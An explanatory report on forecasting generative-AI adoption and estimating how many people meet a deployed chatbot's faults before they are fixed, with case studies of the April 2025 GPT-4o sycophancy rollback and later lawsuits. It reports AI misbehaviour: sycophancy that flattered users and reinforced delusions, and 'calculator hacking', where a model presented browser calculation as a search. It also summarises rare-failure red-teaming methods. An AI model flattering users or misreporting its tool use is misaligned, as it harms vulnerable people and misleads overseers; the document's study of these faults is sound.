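In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most claims about AI's rapid spread confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Their main example is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Almost a year after these models were released, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

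Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, faster than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. Social networks like Instagram are of little use until a user's friends join, Netflix charged a subscription, and Spotify initially required an invitation. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. By their account, ChatGPT had only doubled to 200 million users a year later.

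The wider objection is that organisations change slowly however good the software becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the consequences of the delay are well known. If they are right, a country's user share could reach 80% long before AI changed much of its economy. The slower change would leave more time to find faults before firms depend on AI.

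Surveys support their view that present use is shallow. In a slide presentation, Narayanan paired the finding that 40% of American adults use generative AI with an estimate that it assists only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The published version of the study behind that estimate raises the range to 1 to 7%, which is still small. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they regularly did with AI's help. Adoption exceeded 20% in four out of five occupations, but it exceeded 70% in only one in six, and no individual task exceeded 70%.

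Firms appear to be adopting AI more slowly than workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers used generative AI for work that November.

Depth of use has been growing too, in some places faster than the number of users. The share of employed Americans using AI at work rose by 29% between spring 2025 and spring 2026, from 35.1% to 45.2%, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Use outside work rose by 19%, from 45.9% to 54.8%, according to the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. Allen found that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, though from a low base. Other surveys are less clear, and the Stanford lab notes one in which use at work fell.

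Spending has grown faster than any of these. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that its annualised revenue had risen from about $1 billion at the start of that year to more than $5 billion in August. Microsoft's estimate of the share of people worldwide who use generative AI rose by about a percentage point over roughly the same year. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and developers, so the increase reflects heavier paid use by organisations, not simply more people trying a chatbot.

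Revenue can be a misleading measure of diffusion because a few heavy users can supply most of it. In OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the 10% of firms that use AI most generate 8.3 times as much text per active user as a typical firm, and the gap is widening. Other firms are changing more slowly. Poleg, a writer who charts the economists' data, describes slow growth up to mid-2026 in both the share of work hours that AI assists and the share it saves.

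The growth in use of thinking models doesn't clearly support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor note that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Millions of people started using a more capable system without learning anything new, so earlier use was shallow partly because few people opened the model menu. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about organizational procedures, such as a hospital's, which are harder to change than a menu.

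Bick and colleagues give a reason to expect depth of use to rise some time after the number of users does. Experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and workers whose main tasks suit AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. People may need to put in the time and effort to learn the tool only once, and then carry it into new areas. If so, a country where many people started using AI in 2025 should show deeper use a year or two later, even if its user share barely moves. Forecasters therefore need separate forecasts for user share and depth, but no international series on depth is as long as Microsoft's series on user share.

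### Testing forecasts on later readings

The simplest forecast adds a country's latest rise to its latest reading. In May 2026, a forecaster with Microsoft's first three readings could have done this for the second quarter and then checked the forecast in September. The table also shows the results of adding only two-thirds of the rise.

| AI User Share | First quarter 2026 | Forecast, full rise added | Forecast, two-thirds of rise added | Actual, second quarter |
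|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 37.1% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 40.6% |
| UAE | 70.1% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 73.3% |
| United States | 31.3% | 34.3% | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 17.8% | 19.3% | 18.8% | 18.8% |

Adding the full rise gave forecasts that were too high everywhere, by 2.9 points in South Korea and the UAE, 1.3 in the United States and 0.5 worldwide. The average error was 1.9 points, only slightly better than the 2.4 points from assuming no change.

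Growth may have slowed in the spring of 2026, or it may only appear to have slowed because the readings are unevenly spaced. With the mid-period dates used earlier, the previous rise took 4.5 months and the next took three, so the forecast should have added only two-thirds of the previous rise. That would have cut the average error to half a point. A correction like this is easy to choose once the results are known, so it needs a test on new data. The third quarter of 2026 can provide one. The latest rise and the next both cover three months, so the forecast adds the latest rise in full, which gives 44.1% for South Korea, 76.5% for the UAE, 34.7% for the United States and 19.8% for the world.

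The American survey provides some independent evidence, and its waves are three months apart. Its figure rose by 1.9 points between November 2025 and February 2026, and then by 3.9 points by May, while Microsoft's US figure rose by 3.0 points and then by 1.7. A forecast that repeated the previous rise would have been two points too low for the survey in May, whereas the same rule overshot on Microsoft's data. The survey's acceleration may be noise, because a wave of 5,000 people has a sampling error of roughly 0.7 points either way, and often more after weighting. It could also be seasonal, since the survey's figure rose by 3.9 points in spring 2025 too. Still, a real American slowdown in spring 2026 looks unlikely, and the uneven spacing of Microsoft's figures better explains their smaller second rise in the United States. South Korea and the UAE have no comparable quarterly survey.

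The survey also allows a test over a full year. The table shows forecasts based on its first four waves, from August 2024 to May 2025. Each method fits a line or curve to those four points. Bick and colleagues have since revised the earliest waves, so a forecaster working in 2025 would have had slightly different numbers.

| Method | Forecast for May 2026 | Error against the actual 61.8% | Forecast for May 2030 |
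|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 51.9% | −9.9 | 52% |
| Straight line | 60.6% | −1.2 | 98% |
| Constant percentage growth | 62.2% | +0.4 | 135% |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 100% | 60.4% | −1.3 | 87% |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 70% | 58.5% | −3.3 | 69% |

Three of the methods forecast adoption one year ahead to within 1.3 percentage points, close to the error that sampling alone would produce. The logistic curve did no better than a straight line. Constant percentage growth came closest, but it leads to an impossible 135% four years later, so an accurate one-year forecast doesn't guarantee a sensible model. The curve with a 70% ceiling did worst of the fitted lines and curves, which is mild evidence that the American ceiling on this measure is higher.

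Forecasters can predict national adoption to within a couple of percentage points about a year ahead in a country with good quarterly data and no shock, but a forecast four years ahead is mostly an assumption about the ceiling on adoption. Possible forecasts for 2030 range from 69% to 98%. The first four waves of data could not have narrowed that range, and the next four have only started to.

### Pooling countries

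A forecast for a country with four readings can also use data from other countries. The crudest method is to find a leader that was once at the same level and assume the same gain will follow, but this can go badly wrong. The American share in the first quarter of 2026 was 31.3%, close to South Korea's 30.7% in the second half of 2025. South Korea then gained 6.4 points. The same gain would have put the United States at 37.7% in the next quarter, but the actual figure was 33.0%. Adding the United States' own previous rise would have been much closer.

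Partial pooling is more careful. It starts from the idea that each country has its own speed of adoption but that the speeds cluster around an average. The forecast then uses a mixture:

pooled speed = w × country's own estimate + (1 − w) × average of all countries

w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is how much true speeds vary between countries, and e is the error in the country's own estimate. Suppose a country's log-odds of adoption seem to be rising by 0.05 a month with an error of 0.02, while the average country's rise by 0.03 and s is about 0.01. Then w, the weight on the country's own estimate, is 0.2, and the pooled speed is 0.034. If adoption is now 20% and its ceiling is 100%, pooling lowers the two-year forecast from 45% to 36%. After more readings have cut e to 0.005, w rises to 0.8 and the pooled speed depends mostly on the country's own history.

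Pooling countries works well for typical ones but badly for exceptional ones. The eight economies that had the same level of adoption as South Korea in the first half of 2025 had all gained similar amounts by early 2026. The average gain of any seven of them was within about a point of the eighth's gain, but it differed from South Korea's by nearly seven points. These gains all cover the same months, so they show how alike the countries were, not how well anyone could have predicted their gains.

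Data from leading countries are also more useful for forecasting the speed of adoption than its ceiling, because no leading country has clearly reached one. Forecasts depend too on which countries a model pools. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that differences in workers' characteristics and in the mix of firms account for an important share of the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe. Use also depended on how firms manage staff and whether they encourage AI. A model that pools the United States with Italy without adjusting for such differences would predict that Italy will catch up simply because time passes.

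### Bayesian forecasts and ranges

A Bayesian forecast starts with a range of plausible values, called the prior, and narrows it as data arrive. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two American curves from earlier, with ceilings of 45% and 90%, are equally likely. Suppose also that Microsoft's readings typically stray from the true curve by 1.3 points. At the end of 2026 the curves are only 0.9 points apart, so a reading exactly on the higher one would raise its probability from 50% to just 56%. At the end of 2027 they are 4.4 points apart, and such a reading would raise it above 99%. A real forecast would include every ceiling between and beyond these two, and would take longer to narrow the range.

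Maier and Scherer built a forecasting method for insurers and applied it to privately owned electric cars in Germany. Their prior for the Bass model's p and q comes from estimates for past products, or from expert judgement where none exist. As sales figures come in, the method gives more weight to the combinations of p, q and m that fit them best, so the prior matters less.

The method then draws thousands of combinations and simulates the future under each one. It places the latest sales figure on the curve and adds random ups and downs from there:

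observed adopters = N(t) + σ × n(t) × W(t)

N(t) is the Bass curve, n(t) is the number of new adopters per year, σ sets the size of the disturbances, and W(t) is a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time. The model produces a spread of paths instead of a single line, so the forecaster can give a range that contains, say, 80% of them.

Uncertainty about the ceiling is much larger than uncertainty from random disturbances. If a country gains 5 points a year and σ is 0.2, random disturbances typically move the result by about 1 point after one year and 2 points after four. The American survey forecasts for 2030 differed by up to 29 points because the ceiling was unknown. A range based only on random noise around one fitted curve would therefore be far too narrow.

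Two parts of the method would need to change for generative AI. Priors from past products mostly describe goods that people paid for, and the typical Bass curve was too slow for AI's first three years and too fast for the fourth. Free digital services would make a better reference group. Maier and Scherer also scale the random disturbances to the number of new adopters, so they nearly vanish as the market fills up. That is reasonable for car ownership, but the number of active AI users can change substantially even when nobody new is joining, for example during school holidays.

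The best check on a forecast range is to count how often it contains the outcome. Out of 100 forecasts with an 80% range, about 80 should. Microsoft's data has separate estimates for 111 countries, but these are not 111 separate tests, because the errors in different countries are related. All four forecasts in the holdout test missed in the same direction. A new model or a change in method can shift the errors in many countries at once, so 111 misses in one quarter may be little more evidence than a single miss.

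### Published forecasts

Few organisations publish a forecast of national or worldwide use that clearly defines what counts as use. In Elliott and Rawlings's market-research forecast, the number of monthly users worldwide grows by 37% between 2026 and 2030, or about 8% a year. By comparison, Microsoft's estimate of the share of people worldwide who use generative AI grew by a quarter in the latest year.

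The growth is slower partly because it starts from a higher level. The forecast's 2026 figure of 2.39 billion people equals about 45% of the world's working-age population, though it presumably includes some older and younger users, while Microsoft's share is 18.8%. A growth rate forecast for one definition of adoption can't simply be applied to another. Growth of 37% would take Microsoft's share to about 26% in mid-2030, while continuing its rise of 3.7 points a year would take it to 34%, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% would take it to about 40%.

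Companies' targets are a rougher guide. OpenAI wanted a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. If growth was steady between August 2025 and February 2026, it ended the year with about 840 million, 16% short. Targets are partly meant to motivate staff, so missing one doesn't prove the company's internal forecast was wrong. Within months, growth had sped up to about 100 million users a month, so a forecaster who extended the slower trend would have predicted too few.

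Narayanan and Kapoor decline to make such forecasts. When asked about 2027, they say it will look much like 2025, and they consider detailed scenarios for 2035 meaningless because the outcome depends on political and institutional choices. Their caution is well founded for AI's effects on society, but the share of people who use a chatbot is a much narrower quantity, and the American survey shows it can be predictable over a year.

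### Booms and busts

All the curves so far rise smoothly or level off. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti describe a market that can also collapse. Their model tracks the supply x, demand y and investment z for a technology:

dx/dt = bz − dx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

dz/dt = αxy − cz

Supply grows with investment and decays without it. Demand recovers along a logistic curve towards a limit u, and falls as supply satisfies it. Investment rises when supply meets demand, and falls back at the rate c. The constant α sets how strongly supply and demand affect each other.

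Demand is in balance at cd ÷ (αb), where all three rates of change are zero. Whether it stays there depends on how strongly investment responds. With r, c and d all equal to 1, a standard stability test shows that this balance is stable only if it is above about 19% of u. If u is 100 and αb is 0.02, demand settles at 50. If αb is 0.1, the balance point is 10, and the market swings around it in repeated cycles. Too much investment produces more supply than demand can absorb, so investment falls and supply shrinks until demand recovers and investment rises again.

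Roman and Bertolotti then link several technologies in a network, so that growth in one raises the limit for its neighbours. If investment or the links are strong enough, the cycles become chaotic, and tiny differences in the starting point lead to completely different paths. Long-range forecasts would be impossible in such a market even with perfect knowledge of the equations.

The evidence offered for the combined model is that it reproduces the boom and bust in sales of non-fungible tokens, digital certificates of ownership that people traded heavily in 2021. The data cover 6.1 million transactions between 2017 and April 2021. Tokens are a poor stand-in for chatbots because people bought many of them hoping to resell at a higher price, and that demand can vanish when prices fall. Students who use chatbots for homework would still have a use for them after a stock-market crash. The model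 also tracks demand rather than the number of users, so a fall in demand need not mean that anyone has stopped using AI.

The internet's history suggests that use can keep growing when investment falls. American internet use rose from 20% to 60% between 1997 and 2002, despite the crash in technology shares that began in 2000. Generative AI use may be more vulnerable to a fall in investment, because most people use it for free and somebody else pays for the computing. If funding ran out, companies could restrict their free versions, and some users would leave. In the version of the Bass model that includes quitting, a higher quitting rate lowers long-run use even if the number of people who would like to use AI stays the same.

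## How many people meet a fault before it is fixed?

The faster a service such as ChatGPT gains users, the more people will run into any fault in it before the company removes it. A simple formula gives the number of harmful events a week:

H = N × u × f

Here N is the number of users, u is how many times a week each person uses the service, and f is the chance that a single use ends in a harmful failure. The total depends on how long the fault stays in use:

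events before the fix = H × (detection time + repair time)

Detection time runs from the fault's release until someone able to act recognises it, and repair time runs from then until the fault is out of use. Companies usually recognise a rare fault only after several events have occurred. If recognition takes k events, detection time is k ÷ H, and the total number of events becomes k + H × repair time.

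### One failure in 10 million uses

In a hypothetical example, each person uses a service 10 times a week. One use in 10 million produces a dangerous answer, such as a badly wrong dose of medicine, and the company recognises the problem after 100 such answers.

| Users | Events per week | Detection time | Total with a two-week repair | Total with a one-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 10 weeks | 120 | 101 |
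| 100 million | 100 | 1 week | 300 | 114 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 17 hours | 2,100 | 243 |

A larger service finds the fault much sooner, but more events occur during each day of repair, about 143 with a billion users and 1.4 with 10 million. The large service should therefore focus on repairing faults faster, and the small one on recognising them sooner. Halving the repair time prevents 1,000 events at the large service but only 10 at the small one. Recognising the fault after 50 events instead of 100 prevents 50 at each, which is most of what the small service can prevent.

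Each user of the large service is less likely to be harmed, although more people are harmed in total. About 1 in 480,000 of its users meets the fault, compared with 1 in 83,000 at the small service, because the fault lasts just over two weeks at the large one instead of twelve.

The example assumes that the company hears about every event. If only one victim in 50 reports the problem, 100 reports require 5,000 events. The large service then takes five weeks to recognise the fault, and its total rises from 2,100 to 7,000. The small service would take almost ten years to recognise it. The formula also treats failures as random accidents, so it would underestimate the total for a fault that people can trigger on purpose, since f rises as they tell each other how.

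Ten uses a week is a low figure if every message carries a risk. According to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. A failure in one message in 10 million would have happened 1,800 times a week. Daily messages grew nearly sixfold, from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, while weekly users roughly tripled. A forecast based only on users would therefore have underestimated exposure by about half.

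### Harms that take months to appear

Some harms build up over many conversations. A person may gradually lose the ability to write or decide without a chatbot, or a chatbot may keep agreeing with someone's false belief until it becomes a delusion. Because each reply can look harmless, the relevant measure is how many people have used the system long enough for such harms to develop, not the chance of failure per use.

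Having more users doesn't speed up detection much when a harm is slow to appear. If a harm takes six months of use to show in anyone, the first case will appear no sooner in a service with a billion users than in a small one. By then, many other cases may be developing among the billion users.

The adoption curve matters most here because the number of users can change a lot before a fault is fixed. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August. If use kept doubling every seven months, a harm that came in with an update and went unrecognised for 14 months would expose four times as many people at the end as at the start. At the growth rate of Microsoft's worldwide AI User Share, which rose by about a quarter in the year to mid-2026, the multiple would be only 1.3. ChatGPT's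 actual growth fell between the two, with about 2.3 times as many weekly users in late February 2026 as 13 months earlier.

Fast growth also makes harms that take months to appear look rarer than they are. If the number of users doubles every seven months and nobody quits, 45% of users have joined in the past six months. A harm that takes six months of use to appear can't have affected any of them yet, so a researcher who divides cases by users will find only a little over half the true rate. If the number of users grows 25% a year, only about 10% are that new, and the error is small.

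Recognising a slow harm is also hard because the same problems occur in people who don't use AI. Suppose 1,000 in every million people develop a disorder each year anyway, and a chatbot adds 10 more. Among a million users, chance alone moves the yearly count by about 32 either way, so 10 extra cases would be hard to notice. Among 100 million users, the chatbot adds 1,000 cases and chance moves the count by only about 316. The larger number of users makes the harm easier to detect, but only if someone counts the cases and knows how many there would have been without the chatbot. Doctors who each see one or two of these patients can't tell that cases have increased.

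The number of people at risk is hard to estimate from total use. Chatterji and colleagues classify 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection, which is about 340 million messages a week at the July 2025 volume. A small group of heavy users could account for many of them. Nearly half of all messages from adults came from people under 26, so any harm that grows with use would fall heavily on young people.

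### Updates to a service people already use

A fault in a new product reaches people as they join. If the invented service started with no users and gained a million a week, it would reach 100 events after 14 weeks and about 130 by the end of a two-week repair.

A fault in an update to an existing service reaches all its users at once, so the number of people exposed depends on how many use the service that day, not on the adoption curve. Chatterji and colleagues explain that OpenAI occasionally updates the weights of ChatGPT's models and the system prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with every query. Users don't have to install or agree to the change, and may not notice it. An update to a service with a billion users therefore starts on the bottom row of the table. A fix can reach users just as quickly, so the two weeks in the example are mostly spent finding and testing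 one.

Companies can also gain many users overnight by adding AI to a product people already use. Epoch AI gives Google Search and WhatsApp as examples, and suggests that such additions probably explain Meta's claim of a billion monthly users for its assistant. Many of those people may have opened it by accident, but a fault could still reach them.

A staged release, which gives an update to a small share of users first, limits the damage. In the example, releasing to 1% of a billion users for a week would cause about 10 events, and extending the release to 10% would bring the total to 100 six days later. If the company then returned everyone to the old version within a day, the total would be about 114, compared with 2,100 for a full release and a two-week repair. Most of the reduction comes from returning to the old version, since a full release with a one-day return would cause 243 events.

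The company should compare the two versions over the same days. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Comparing this week's users of a new version with last month's users of the old one could therefore hide a fault or suggest one that doesn't exist.

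Staged release works poorly for faults that affect few people at a time. If two million of the billion users write in Swahili, a random 1% contains 20,000 of them, and a one-in-10-million failure that occurs only in Swahili would appear among them about once a year. A two-week stage is also too short to catch a harm that takes six months to develop.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A company can't withdraw downloaded copies of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, so repair time depends on how quickly people switch to a corrected version. Suppose 10 million people use products built on a faulty open-weight model, the fault at first causes the same 10 events a week as before, and half of the remaining copies go out of use each year. About 750 more events would occur after the fault is recognized, compared with 20 for a hosted service that takes two weeks to repair.

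Faults are also harder to detect because no single company receives all the complaints. If 200 firms each serve 50,000 of those users, each firm would see about one event every 20 weeks and take 38 years to collect 100. Together they would have 100 after ten weeks, so they would need to share their reports. Some copies will also run on private computers whose owners report to nobody.

Open weights also let outside researchers examine the model directly, so they may find a fault before it has hurt anyone. But if a fault could cause serious harm even once, the company has to find it before publishing the weights.

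### Finding rare failures before release

Ordinary tests are too small to find a failure as rare as the one in the example. A tester would need about 30 million trial uses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a typical set of test questions has hundreds or thousands.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests larger and more like real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes taking past ChatGPT conversations and replacing the old model's reply with one from the new model. Software then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast of how often a misbehaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

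Williams and colleagues found that when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. An older test, made of prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was right 54% of the time on the same kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation did less well when rates had changed little. For GPT-5.4, it beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same in only 11 of the 20 categories.

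Williams and colleagues' worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2. An error that large makes the exposure estimate wrong by the same factor, so a company that expected 100 events a week would get about 2,100. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

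OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume, a fault just below that limit would occur almost 90,000 times a week. OpenAI also notes that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of catching even one case would be about 10%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that a test hasn't yet produced. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a question that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every question in a test, then look at how the highest values rise as the number of questions grows.

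The researchers use a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods. In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest question in 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest in 100,000 has a probability of about 1 in 2,400. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

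They tested the method on automatically written requests for instructions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts are useful as warnings, but they are rough. If the failure rate in the invented example were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the total for a billion users could be anywhere from 300 to 20,100.

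The forecasts also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. A week of ChatGPT messages is 18,000 times larger than a test of a million questions. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work at that scale but have not checked. They assume that people ask the same kinds of question after release as in the test. This is doubtful for a service that is still spreading, because new users from other countries and occupations may use it differently, and a better model may lead existing users to ask for things they never tried.

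Estimating each question's probability by asking it thousands of times is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 10 to 20. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it:

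estimated risk = average of (original model's probability of the answer ÷ altered model's probability of it) × h

Here h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the altered copy gives a particular harmful answer once in 10 attempts and the original would give it once in 100,000, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a case.

Testing a request only once can be misleading. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once, but to 74% at least once when asked 10,000 times. Wording also mattered. An innocent rephrasing of one request about spreading xenophobia raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The f in the exposure formula is therefore an average over millions of wordings, and a few bad ones can account for most of it. The technique also needs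 the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with still rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It breaks each event into a chain of more likely steps, just as nine successive one-in-ten chances make a one-in-a-billion chance. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training a model so that forecasts of its rare failures become more accurate. A model trained this way could still fail often, but a company would have a better idea of how often before releasing it.

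Forecasts could also continue after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use and estimating how much longer the service can run before a failure becomes likely. A company that did this well could start a repair before the first harmful event, reducing k to zero.

None of these methods would reveal a harm that develops slowly, because they judge single answers. OpenAI found that simulating several turns of a conversation didn't meaningfully improve its estimates, but its 20 categories were things a model can do wrong in one reply. Angell and colleagues propose adding a simulated user to test longer exchanges. To reveal dependence, the simulated user would have to change over months of contact as a real person does, and researchers could check whether it did only by following real people for as long.

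## How quickly are faults in deployed systems found and fixed in practice?

Finding and fixing a fault can take anywhere from a few days to well over a year. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update five days after the rollout began. Other harms built up slowly in private conversations, and several American states have since sued over them. OpenAI added a standard pre-release test for one of these harms about 17 months after launching the model involved in many of the cases.

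### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please people at the expense of honesty. It flattered them and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong.

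After complaints about the tone of a ChatGPT update, OpenAI changed the system prompt late at night, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

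OpenAI took about three days to detect the fault and about two to repair it, but many people still encountered it. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If each sent 26 messages a week, the average that July, ChatGPT handled about 1.9 billion messages a day, or more than 7 billion between Friday and Tuesday. That is an upper limit on affected replies, because other models answered some of the messages and many GPT-4o replies would have been much the same before the update.

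This fault was easy to notice because it was so common that anyone who chatted for a while was likely to see it. It also appeared suddenly, so people could compare ChatGPT with the version they had used the week before.

### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more high-scoring ones. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new score weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery. Changes to the model's memory and training data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

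The company then tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. As in the training, the trial treated users' approval as a sign of quality, so it could miss the same faults. More users would have made the result more precise but no more useful. Similarly, a staged release limits the damage only if somebody measures the right thing during the first stage.

None of the other checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

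The simulated deployments described earlier mostly help find rare failures, but the flattery was frequent, and a few hundred test conversations could have revealed it if anyone had scored them for it. OpenAI said it would add such a test, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, and announce even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

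### Harms that took a year or more to surface

The withdrawal of the flattering update in April 2025 returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and lawsuits have since blamed GPT-4o for much more serious harms. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names it as the model in five cases: two suicides, a death from a combination of drugs, a mass killing in Canada and a man's weeks-long delusion. One of the suicides was that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died earlier in April 2025, before the flattering update was released, so that update can't have contributed.

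These are allegations, and OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in earlier cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. The dates still show how long the alleged harms took to draw a public response.

| Date | Event | Months since GPT-4o's launch |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | 0 |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | 11 |
| August 2025 | His family sues OpenAI | 15 |
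| October 2025 | OpenAI adds emotional reliance to its standard safety tests | 17 |
| December 2025 | State attorneys general write to the main chatbot companies | 19 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o | 21 |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | 25 |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue | 29 |

The December letter asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others for stronger safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). The Iowa Attorney General published a letter on the same subject that lists poisonings and hospitalisations for psychosis. According to that letter, flattering and delusional answers had also harmed people with no earlier vulnerability. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* gives the retirement date for GPT-4o.

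Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also accuse the company of failing to disclose known risks. If that is true, OpenAI recognised the faults well before the states did, and most of the delay was in fixing them.

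Lawsuits are a poor guide to how quickly faults are found, because a state has to collect evidence and choose a legal argument before it sues, long after someone first noticed the problem. OpenAI's own documents are better evidence. On 2 May 2025 it wrote that it was researching emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, but that this work was not yet part of its release checks. On 27 October, almost six months later, it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests.

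### Why slow harms are hard to see

A single reply can reveal little about a fault, as the delusion case in the Florida complaint shows. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school, that his ideas about mathematics were a historic breakthrough, and kept reassuring him when he doubted it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later reviewed the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

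OpenAI could have calculated such figures automatically, but a high rate of agreement might not have made Brooks's conversations stand out. The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The two measures differ, but both suggest that ChatGPT normally agrees with users. A useful alarm would have to be based on what the chatbot agreed with and for how long.

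OpenAI has estimated how many conversations such an alarm would need to catch. In October 2025, about 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so these shares amount to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. These figures don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because any service that large will have many users in distress.

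Such low rates make false alarms a serious problem. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a program flags 80% of them and one in 1,000 of everyone else. For every million users, it would flag 560 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Human reviewers could not settle every case either, since the clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge the model's replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

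Once OpenAI measured the problem, it made large improvements quickly. It built a difficult test of conversations with people showing signs of psychosis, mania or delusion. The GPT-5 version released on 15 August 2025 behaved as the company wanted in 27% of them, and a newer version, dated 3 October, did so in 92%. OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies in such conversations fell by 65% in actual use. It had released the August version more than three months after publishing what it had learned from the flattery incident.

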